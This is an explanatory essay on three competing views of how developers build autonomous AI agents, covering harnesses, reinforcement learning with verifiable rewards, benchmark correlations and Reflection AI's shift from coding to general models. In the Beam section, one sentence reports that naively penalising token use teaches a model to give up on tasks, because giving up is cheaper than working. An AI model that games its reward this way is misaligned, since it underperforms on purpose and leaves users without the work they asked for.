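# Coding First, General Capability, or Verifiable Domains First: Three Views on How to Build Autonomous AI Agents

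## What the three views disagree about

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and responding to the results with little human help. The most familiar ones write computer programs. AI companies want agents that can do most of what a person does at a computer, but developers and forecasters disagree about how that will come about. Some say companies should solve coding first. Others expect abilities to improve together as companies train models more broadly. A third group expects progress to come first on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They disagree partly about where to invest and partly about what will happen.

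### An agent at work

Take a job that Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, use as an illustration: review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which vendor contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent has to break it down before it can do anything:

1. Find the contracts and the finance workbook that tracks spending.
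2. Work out the criteria, such as the budget target and the notice periods for cancelling.
3. List the active subscriptions and their renewal dates.
4. Pull usage data from each tool's admin dashboard.
5. Put monthly and annual prices on one basis.
6. Match spending against use.
7. Look into odd cases, such as a rarely used tool that some critical system depends on.
8. Write the recommendation.

Most of these steps split into smaller steps. When Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one office task that an agent had completed, they counted 42 tool uses and found goals nested ten levels deep. AI researchers call this kind of work a long-horizon task, meaning one with many steps that depend on each other, which would often take a skilled person hours.

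An agent can fail at this task in some ways that have little to do with contracts. It might convert every price to a monthly figure, which makes comparison easy but hides that one annual contract renews itself next week. Or it might notice that automated accounts produce most of a tool's activity, then include only the human logins in the comparison, so that a heavily used tool looks idle. A good part of the dispute is about whether most of the difficulty lies in keeping track of details like these, in which case practice on any long job should help, or in knowing how companies buy software, in which case practice on something else won't help much.

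A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, lets it open a workbook. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition of an agent, which is a model plus a harness. The model writes a structured request, such as the word "search" and a query. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads before continuing.

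*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop used by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The harness sets up the instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, condenses the accumulated text if it has grown too long, and starts the next round. If the model outputs a final answer instead, the harness delivers it and the loop stops.

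The harness, meaning the software around the model, can matter a lot. In September 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reported, in Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, wide gaps between Claude Code and both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, even when all three used the same Claude model. That is one user's impression, not a measurement. Still, it means that improvements in coding agents may come from the harness as much as from the model, and a better harness for coding may or may not help an agent that reviews contracts.

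### How developers train the model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it written by people. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Some of it is further imitation, in which the model learns to copy examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that matters most here, has the model attempt problems and makes its successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely.

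In reinforcement learning, a person or a program has to judge which of the model's attempts succeeded. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives this as the main reason companies trained their reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and code. When people grade the attempts, the model gets only as many tries as the company can pay graders for, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. The main limit is computing power if the grader is a program, called a verifier, such as a set of software tests or a checker for mathematical proofs. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers established RLVR on mathematics and on following instructions, the Chinese company DeepSeek scaled it up on mathematics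 and short programs with its R1 model, and developers have since applied it to long software-engineering jobs.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. In the version that Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls the dominant one for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

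advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times. Two attempts pass the check and earn a reward of 1 each, and six fail and earn 0.

- The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433.
- Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73.
- Each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

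Training then makes the model more likely to produce what it wrote in the two passing attempts and less likely to produce what it wrote in the six failures, with a limit on how far one update can go. The positive and negative advantages balance, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58. *SPPO* (2026) gives the general formula: with a pass rate of p, a success gets √((1−p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rare successes therefore count for more, so if only one attempt in eight had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

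If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and, as *F-GRPO* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from the task. Roitman's rule of thumb is to keep tasks that the current model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. A verifier for contract reviews is therefore no use for training until the model can complete some contract reviews, or at least easier versions of them. That initial competence has to come from pretraining or from practice at other work, so even someone who thinks verifiers decide everything has to start with a model that has some general ability.

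The method also assigns credit crudely. As *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it applies one advantage to everything the model wrote during an attempt. If an agent makes 41 sensible tool calls and one that ruins the attempt, training discourages all 42. Developers have several ways to reduce this problem. For example, each office task that Ritchie and colleagues used came with a Python program that checked several criteria separately, so an attempt could earn part of the reward without meeting all of them.

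### How anyone can tell that an agent has improved

Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. In one reported case, Ritchie and colleagues trained an openly available model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, rose by 5.8 percentage points. They hypothesize that the long office tasks taught the model to manage goals better. Their employer, Surge AI, sells training data and has an interest in results like this one.

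A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in its public set, in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. Ritchie and colleagues report pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. The single attempt matters because a company whose agent reviews contracts usually wants it to be right the first time, without someone having to choose the best of many reviews. By contrast, Toner recounts that OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a well-known reasoning test after making 1,024 attempts at each problem, with an undisclosed method for choosing which answer to submit.

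Pass@1 measures how often an agent succeeds on a set of tasks, but not how hard those tasks are. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures difficulty by how long the work takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times paid, skilled professionals on each task, runs the agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

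People often misread this number. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, chosen so that a program can score them. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence about work that is both code-like and checkable, but all three views expect progress there, so it can't by itself decide between them.

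### Where the views part

In the coding-first view, a developer should make an agent excellent at software before anything else, because an agent that can write and run programs can use them to do most other work on a computer. Lambert's essay leans toward this view, calling coding a "path to general agents", as does the start-up poolside, which chose coding as its first major capability. Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) states the ultimate goal of this approach, a system that does most cognitive work on a computer.

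Proponents of the general-capability view see coding as one of many abilities that improve together as developers train larger models on broader material. They cite the correlation between scores on different tests, which statisticians summarise as a general factor. They can also point to the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, where OpenAI's models outscored every human team. Lambert quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company used general-purpose models and trained none of them specifically for the contest.

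The verifiable-first view holds that progress comes early in mathematics and code because programs can easily grade an agent's attempts, and that it will come next in whatever other work developers find a way to grade. On this view, coding is special only because it is easy to test.

The division into three views is a convenience for analysis and has no known author. Many people and companies hold parts of more than one view. Poolside, for example, calls software engineering "a proxy for general intelligence" and, in the same sentence, a rich setting for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The first description is an argument that coding leads to everything else, and the second is an argument about verifiers. Because code can be checked, both arguments recommend much the same work today, which is to write many programming tasks with tests and train on them. They would differ on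 how to spend new funding. Someone persuaded only by the first would spend it on harder and longer software jobs, while someone persuaded only by the second would build graders for fields such as accounting or circuit design.

Where a developer should spend effort and which abilities a forecaster should expect to improve next are separate questions, though people tend to conflate them. A company might sensibly put everything into coding because coding sells, while its own forecasters expect no great improvement at contract review. A forecaster might also expect nearly all abilities to improve together and still advise a small company to pick one.

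Treating these questions as one also makes the evidence easy to misread. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, argues that coding agents were practically the only competent agents that year because the industry had put its effort into automating engineering. If that is right, the early lead of coding agents reflects that effort. It doesn't show that coding is unusually easy to automate, much less that other work will follow.

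The three views disagree mostly about two questions Toner raises in an essay: where else, beyond mathematics and coding, can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much will improvement in the graded areas spill over into other tasks? If spillover is large, coding-first developers can continue as they are and other abilities will improve too, which is also roughly what the general-capability view predicts. If spillover is small but automatic grading spreads to new areas, the verifiable-first view is right and forecasters should watch for new graders. If spillover is small and grading doesn't spread, agents will become excellent at programming but remain mediocre at tasks such as reviewing contracts. Toner thinks continued fast progress requires wider automatic grading, large spillover, or both, and that some of each has already happened.

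Forecasts that depend on this differ widely. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who surveyed the evidence in July, counts the gap between clean, well-specified work and messy real work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) is sceptical of the whole approach. He observes that AI companies are training skills into models one at a time, with a supply chain of firms building practice environments for web browsers and Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, all this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

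The dilemma seems to leave out a middle possibility, at least for agents that do computer work, and this is Toner's own guess. On this view, automatic grading reaches some further areas, though only a small part of what people want done. The resulting skills carry over enough that a modest set of hand-made examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands, can bring a model up to excellent performance in each new area. Toner can't say how wide an "area" would be. One set of examples might cover being a personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting.

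## The case for solving coding first

Developers who want to solve coding first have four different reasons for it:

1. Skills that an agent learns by programming, such as planning, debugging and checking its own work, carry over to other jobs.
2. Code is a means of action, so an agent that can write and run programs can operate most other software.
3. An AI that programs well can speed up AI research, including research on whatever it still does badly.
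4. Coding products bring in revenue, users and experience, which pay for the next round of training.

Each of these reasons could be true even if the other three were false. An agent might learn nothing about vendor contracts from programming and still be able to write the script that collects the contract data. A company might make a lot of money from coding agents that never become good at anything else. People who favour coding first often give two or three of the reasons together, which makes the case look more unified than it is.

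### Reflection AI's two-step plan

Reflection AI made an especially bold version of the case. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded the company in 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind, where they had worked together on post-training for the Gemini models. Antonoglou had also helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In March 2025 Reflection AI said it believed that "solving autonomous coding will enable superintelligence more broadly". It planned to build a superintelligent coding system first, then "use this blueprint to expand to all other categories of computer-based work".

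Laskin had earlier held a different view. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, he said the company was thinking about web agents, coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer, and that it was important to find one training recipe that worked for all of them. Other labs were training on mathematics and code and hoping that the reasoning would generalise, which he thought was "still not really addressing the problem head on".

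He meant the problem of depth. AlphaGo could plan far ahead but only play Go, while language models could handle almost any subject but were unreliable on long tasks because their errors accumulate. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed an office task with 42 tool uses. If an agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and any error ruins the job, it succeeds with probability 0.98⁴², or about 43%. If it learns to notice and repair half of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 1% and it succeeds about 66% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, since real errors aren't independent and many are harmless. Still, a habit of checking for errors would help a lot on any long job, wherever the agent learned it.

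### What carries over

Programming looks like a good place for an agent to learn to find out why something failed. Programmers spend much of their time doing this, and an agent that practises on code can do it thousands of times. Reflection claimed in its announcement that the advances a fully autonomous coding system needs, such as better reasoning and repeated self-improvement, would "extend naturally" to other computer work. Miessler (2026) goes further in *Coding is a Meta-Task*, arguing that code is a structured kind of problem solving, so a model that gets better at coding also gets better at solving all kinds of problems.

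Neither cites an experiment. Some developers' training choices suggest that they believe a more modest version. Microsoft AI (2026) reports giving extra weight to science, mathematics and coding in a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, to give its MAI-Thinking-1 model a strong foundation for learning to reason. But coding was only one of these subjects, and Microsoft AI adds that these early stages don't determine how a model should solve long-horizon tasks. Only controlled transfer experiments can show how much coding practice contributes. The one by Ritchie and colleagues suggests that office work and software engineering share some skills, but it tested whether training on office work helps with software, not whether training on software helps with office work.

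The word "blueprint" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model's skills carry over, in which case a company that trains a model on code also gets a decent contract reviewer at little extra cost. Or it could mean that the developers' methods carry over. The company would then still have to collect contract-review tasks, build a practice environment and find a way to grade the results. It would only avoid having to invent the training system again.

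Reflection's 2025 statement seems to promise that coding skills themselves will carry over to other work, since it says that similar capabilities "seamlessly transfer". Seven months later, Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* said the company was "now bringing these methods to general agentic reasoning". The claim that the methods carry over is weaker and much easier to believe. People who put verifiers first could accept it too, because they also expect developers to apply the methods used for coding to any work they can grade.

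### Code as a way to operate other software

Laskin seems to use "coding" to mean doing any task on a computer by writing code, which makes Reflection's plan seem less of a leap. Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI*, an AI-written summary of his launch interview with the podcast Latent Space, explains the reasoning. Code suits language models because they learned from text, whereas a mouse and a screen suit people, who have good spatial sense. To teach a model fine mouse movements, a developer would have to collect a lot of noisy data, but the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of code. The MAD Podcast's July 2025 episode, *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence*, has a chapter titled "Coding as the Shortcut: Hands, Legs & Brain for AI".

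Suppose the company in the contract example has 60 software subscriptions. An agent that works through the screen has to open 60 dashboards and find and click the export button on each, and it could make a mistake at any click. An agent that works through code can write one program that requests usage data from every tool that allows it, converts all the prices to annual ones and lists the contracts whose notice period ends this month. If a price looks odd, a person can read the program to see where it came from, and the agent can correct a line and run it again.

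Code extends what an agent can do and makes its work more precise, but the agent still has to judge which quantity matters. In the earlier example, an agent concluded that a heavily used tool was idle because it counted only human logins. If that agent wrote a program to count them, the count would be accurate and the conclusion would still be wrong. So this argument could be entirely correct without showing that agents will do well at the work that code makes possible.

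It may also matter less with time. Laskin argued that training data for using a mouse and screen would be expensive and noisy. That is a reason to do code first, but it doesn't imply that screens will stay hard for agents. Patel describes firms that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel to provide this kind of training. Some software has no programming interface, so an agent meant to do most of what a person does at a computer will need to use screens at least some of the time.

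### Faster research, and revenue

Much AI research consists of writing and running code, so an AI that programs well could speed it up. Miessler has this in mind when he says that a model improving at coding is "getting better at getting better". This argument holds even if coding skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. If coding agents let researchers run more experiments, researchers can use some of them to improve whatever the agents do badly, such as contract review. But the argument assumes that programming is a large part of what holds researchers back, and people disagree about that.

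The commercial argument is easier to check. Turing Post (2026) put the annualised revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code above $2.5 billion by March 2026, about a year after its launch. Coding agents also gained users quickly. Lambert's September 2025 Interconnects essay cited a public dashboard showing that programmers had accepted more than a million code changes from the web version of OpenAI's Codex, over 80% of those it had submitted. The dashboard's makers warn that Codex works in private and submits only finished changes, which inflates its acceptance rate.

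Experience is harder to measure but may matter as much. Haldar, in *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, points out that the people who build AI models are programmers. They use coding agents to write the code that improves the models, so they run into the agents' flaws first and have a strong personal reason to fix them. Lambert saw wide gaps between coding products that used the same model. He doubts that Anthropic's engineers are enough better at software design in general to explain the gaps, and instead credits their long in-house experience of getting the most out of models.

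None of this shows that coding leads to other abilities. Because coding pays for itself, the industry's heavy spending on it is poor evidence that the industry believes coding skill carries over to other areas. Miessler more or less concedes this by giving money as the probable main reason that labs optimise for coding, and only then offering the theory that coding improves everything else.

### Lambert's case

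Lambert's own argument for coding relies less on a theory of intelligence. He calls coding "arguably the last tractable, general domain of continued progress" that most people can experience for themselves, and he reaches this view by ruling out the alternatives. The quality of chatbots' prose had levelled off. Models had become remarkably good at mathematics, but very few people benefit directly from better theoretical mathematics. Models' ability to do new science was too unproven for developers to aim at. That left coding, which was already useful and kept improving.

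Lambert was writing in September 2025, and his judgement about science is now out of date, which somewhat weakens the word "last". His observation about coding holds up better. He describes models completing single functions in about 2021, writing short scripts in 2022 and building small projects in 2025, and he guessed that they would build complex production systems in about 2027. Anyone who programs could notice each of these steps in their own work. Part of his claim, then, is that coding is where an ordinary user can most easily notice that a model has improved, which could be true even if models improve more in other areas.

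More boldly, Lambert expects people to see coding agents as "doing far more than writing code", because an agent that writes and runs programs offers a new way of using a computer. As an example, he gathered his own articles, interviews and notes into a folder of about 400,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and asked a coding agent to find references for new posts. He calls the project "very underbaked", though the agent did find something useful for the essay.

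Lambert's account of where OpenAI's coding model came from fits the coding-first view less well. GPT-5-Codex was a slightly adjusted version of GPT-5, a general model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex had worked alone for more than seven hours at a time on large tasks, but Lambert says its test scores were only a little better than GPT-5's and the main gain was in how it behaved while coding. The coding-first plan needs broad ability to come from coding, but in this case a strong coding agent came from a broad model with some specialisation at the end.

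### What Reflection AI has done since

Reflection never publicly showed a superintelligent coding system. In July 2025 it announced Asimov, an agent that reads and explains a company's code but does not write it. Eight months later, Turing Post found that people who wanted to try Asimov could not join the waiting list. Anthropic had launched Claude Code in February 2025, a few weeks before Reflection published its plan, so the revenue and users that coding was supposed to bring went largely to other companies.

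By October 2025, Reflection AI had changed its mission. It announced $2 billion of new funding and said it would build "frontier open intelligence", meaning highly capable models that anyone can download and run. It described autonomous coding as a milestone it had already reached. When Turing Post asked Antonoglou whether the company was still aiming for a coding model, he replied, "It's a general agent model." Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company as a coding venture, revised its announcement to match. The August 2026 version of Lightspeed's *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025) still lists autonomous coding as part of Reflection's work, alongside models for reasoning and for agentic tasks in general.

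Antonoglou gave Turing Post two reasons for the change. Reinforcement learning at the frontier needs "an extremely powerful base model" to start from, and no Western company was releasing one openly. Meta's Llama 4 had turned out weaker than he had hoped. Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile published by Reflection's investor Sequoia Capital, adds a commercial reason. The best open models were Chinese, and Reflection could not credibly sell something built on a Chinese model to its likely customers, which were governments and regulated companies. So Reflection decided to pretrain its own model.

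The result was Beam, which the company announced on 5 October 2026 and released on 16 October. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection ran more than 100 million practice attempts over four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. That is over 40 attempts a second, too many for any team of human graders to keep up with. Reflection also penalised the model for using more tokens than it needed. Antonoglou told Marshall that doing this naively teaches a model not to solve the task, since giving up uses fewer tokens than working, and that making a model both brief and successful takes a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

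Reflection describes Beam as a workhorse for coding and agent work, and markets it mainly on cost. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that in the company's own tests it scored about the same as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that its maker had already replaced. Marshall notes that Beam scores below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line, and Pogorelec (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*.

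Reflection changed course because of a gap in the market and a shortage of suitable base models. Neither reason bears on whether coding skills carry over, so the change is mostly not a failure of the coding-first idea. It doesn't show that the plan worked either, since the company moved on to general agents without publishing evidence that its coding work had made them better. Antonoglou's remark about base models does bear on the argument. Laskin had said something similar in 2024, when the best coding agents solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks on a standard software benchmark. He thought that even an agent with a success rate of about 13% was good enough to begin with, because it gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on. Coding-first developers therefore depend on broad training that they or another company have already done.

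### Whether coding is a special case

The main objection to this approach, made in Haldar's essay, is that coding agents are unusual, so their success is weak evidence about other work. Programmers have put online both their code and a record of how they work, including tests, code reviews, debugging strategies and post-mortems. A model trained on this record learns to run the tests after changing the code. There is far less public writing about daily work in materials science or manufacturing, and Haldar thinks most of what experts in such fields know is tacit, meaning that they use it without having written it down and often couldn't explain it.

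The other difference is how quickly feedback arrives. A programmer can run a program and see at once whether it works. A marketing team may wait months to learn whether customers responded, and a client may not find out for years whether a lawyer's advice was good.

This objection weakens the carry-over argument most. If a coding agent does well because it has read thousands of accounts of how to repair a broken program, that reading won't help it much when a vendor refuses to lower a price. The objection also weakens the argument from experience, because few AI researchers negotiate software contracts for a living, and the people harmed by a bad contract agent won't be able to retrain it. But even if programming is an unusual profession, coding agents still bring in revenue, may speed up AI research, and can use code to operate other software.

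Haldar probably also makes coding sound tidier than it is. He writes that code "either works or it doesn't", but Laskin pointed out in 2024 that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Software companies have plenty of tacit knowledge too. Reflection built Asimov because it thought engineers spend huge amounts of time working out how a system behaves and why somebody made an unrecorded decision years ago. Coding agents became useful anyway, which suggests that tacit knowledge slows agents down but doesn't stop them. Still, Reflection considered it the real bottleneck even in software, which is unusually well documented, and that seems to support Haldar's view.

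The usual reply is that people can recast many jobs as programs acting on files, as Lambert did with his archive. In contract review, for example, the contracts are documents and the spending is in a workbook, so an agent that has them all in one folder can do much of the work by writing scripts. The agent also gets some of coding's quick feedback, because a short program can check that every active subscription appears exactly once, that the totals match the finance workbook and that no renewal date has passed. Haldar himself says that most fields need better workflows, meaning fixed sequences of steps, more than they need agents that improvise. Such workflows are very often programs, and coding agents are best at writing programs.

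This reply covers a good deal of office work, but not the recommendation at the end. No check on the folder can show whether cancelling a contract was wise, and the company may not find out until something breaks the following spring. Recasting the job also doesn't capture the tacit knowledge it depends on. Haldar says that start-ups building agents for lawyers or accountants have to employ experts, or sit beside them for a long time, to get that knowledge written down. If only the finance director knows why a company keeps a rarely used tool, the agent will have to know to ask.

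## The case that abilities rise together

Supporters of the general-capability view make a historical argument, based on how language models first became general, and a statistical one, based on how strongly models' scores on different tests correlate.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the historical argument in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was at OpenAI when it built GPT-1, which learned from roughly a billion words of literary text that he remembers as fan fiction. OpenAI tested the model on other kinds of writing and found that getting better at stories didn't help much with the rest. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects, and the researchers saw real generalisation for the first time. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of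 houses with their prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern. It was in effect doing linear regression, though not very well, without having seen that exact exercise before.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning to go the same way. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics competitions, then added code, and are now adding many other tasks. He thinks models will generalise more as this range widens. When Patel repeated his objection to practice environments for skills like Excel, Amodei replied that Anthropic collects many tasks so that the model will also cope with tasks outside the collection. He said the company isn't trying to teach the model every skill, just as nobody tried to show GPT-2 every sentence.

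This fits a wider theory that Amodei wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new methods matter very little compared with computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that keeps working at large scale, and a couple of technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. Predicting text is one such goal, and completing tasks for a reward is another. Amodei says reinforcement learning now improves as predictably as pretraining did. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, a model's score rises with the logarithm of its training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points.

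The analogy is suggestive but has weaknesses. GPT-2 was more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, and computing power comes first on Amodei's own list. Breadth was also easy to get in pretraining because people had already written the web pages, but every reinforcement-learning task needs an environment and a way to grade the result. Even if Amodei is right about generalisation, developers might need many years to build enough tasks to achieve it. He doesn't say how many would be enough, and he is a little less confident about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel.

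In a more recent example, OpenAI's general-purpose models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC world finals, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). This is evidence that winning a programming contest doesn't require a specialised programming system.

But companies trained even their general-purpose reasoning models heavily on code. Contest problems also come with automatic tests, so someone who favors starting with verifiable domains would have expected early success on them. The result shows that OpenAI didn't need contest-specific training, but we can't tell from it whether the models won because they had learned from a wide range of material or because they had solved a huge number of similar problems.

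### Scores that move together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.68 for tests from different categories and 0.79 for tests from the same one. (One passage of its write-up swaps these two figures, but its summary describes the correlations across categories as nearly as high as those within them, which only makes sense if 0.68 is the figure for different categories.) So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test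 would.

Statisticians often summarise a table of correlations with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Suppose there are four tests and every pair correlates at exactly 0.73. If the scores are scaled so that each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The best weights are equal because the four tests are interchangeable here.

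- The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.73 = 12.76, because there are six pairs and each counts twice.
- The method requires weights whose squares add up to 1, so each weight is ½, which divides the variance by 4 and gives 3.19.
- The first component therefore has 3.19 ÷ 4, or about 80%, of the total variance.

The other three components split the remaining 20% equally. With k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. That share falls towards r as the number of tests grows, so 39 tests with the same correlations would give about 74%. The first component's share of the variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

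Real benchmark scores show the same pattern, though less neatly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham analysed the scores behind Epoch's general index, which combined 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics test, with coding tests in between. Half is well short of 74%, but Burnham had more missing scores and had to estimate them from those of similar models.

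Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, had more complete data, with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a related method that models only the variation that tests share. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, meaning it correlated strongly with the factor. If all the correlations between benchmarks were equal, each would be about 0.75, very close to Epoch AI's median. The first component of human mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, so by this measure abilities are more strongly correlated in language models than in people.

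### One number for each model

Epoch AI uses this regularity to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, which is useful because a benchmark stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right. The method resembles the scoring of some school examinations. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, with

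expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 about 73%, and one at 130 about 27%. A computer finds the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (a) that best fit all the known scores. Because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, the results can all be placed on one scale.

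The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

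Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can score low despite excelling at its speciality, and that developers can inflate a model's score by training towards popular benchmarks. The index also can't show that models have one general ability, because Epoch AI designed it to fit one number to each model. The good fit shows that one number summarises the scores well, but there may be several reasons for that.

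### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look like this. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, and developers invest in all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

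Suppose a company releases four models over two years, and they score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of three tests, which cover coding, mathematics and contract review. In the deep world, the company found ways to raise one underlying ability, while in the contingent world it had three teams whose budgets grew together. In both worlds, the scores are perfectly correlated and the first component explains all of the variance. If the company then closed its contract-review team and kept the other two, the fifth model would still improve at contract review in the deep world but would stay at about 80 in the contingent world. Analysis of the first four models cannot show which would happen, though transfer experiments can help.

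Burnham thinks AlphaGo's narrow skill at Go fits a contingent world. But a few years later, language models trained only to predict web text began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another, which looked much more like a deep world.

Psychologists have had a similar argument since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies their distinction between a statistical regularity and a real capacity that causes it to language models. A general factor could be either, and evidence of the regularity isn't evidence of the capacity. Krakauer also cites Godfrey Thomson's objection to Spearman. If each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even though no single ability causes them all.

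Thomson's idea suggests a third possibility between Burnham's two worlds. Coding and contract review may both require reading instructions carefully, keeping track of quantities and noticing contradictions. Practice at coding would then help with contract review only to the extent that they share these skills. This seems more plausible than either extreme, and it also predicts high correlations.

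Forecasts depend on which world we are in. Burnham expects broad progress to continue even in a contingent world, because developers have enough money and flexible enough methods to keep improving their models at everything at once. But they would have to pay for every gain, so progress would depend on investment continuing to grow. Models would also improve more slowly at work that few customers pay for. In a deep world, models would get better even at jobs no developer had thought about.

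### What "Claudiness" suggests

Burnham's second component was much smaller than the first and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to several agent benchmarks, including simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio. It gave negative weights to tests of video understanding and visual physics, and to the hardest tier of the research mathematics test. Burnham couldn't interpret this pattern until a colleague said it described Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

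Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were very good at agent tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for a contingent world. If one ability drove everything, a company could hardly make its models' abilities so uneven by choosing what to work on.

The component might also offer some support for solving coding first. Anthropic was known for coding, but the agent benchmarks with the largest weights mostly aren't programming tests. Practice at coding may have helped Claude with office work and operating a computer, or Anthropic may have trained it for those tasks as well. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, or between the two worlds.

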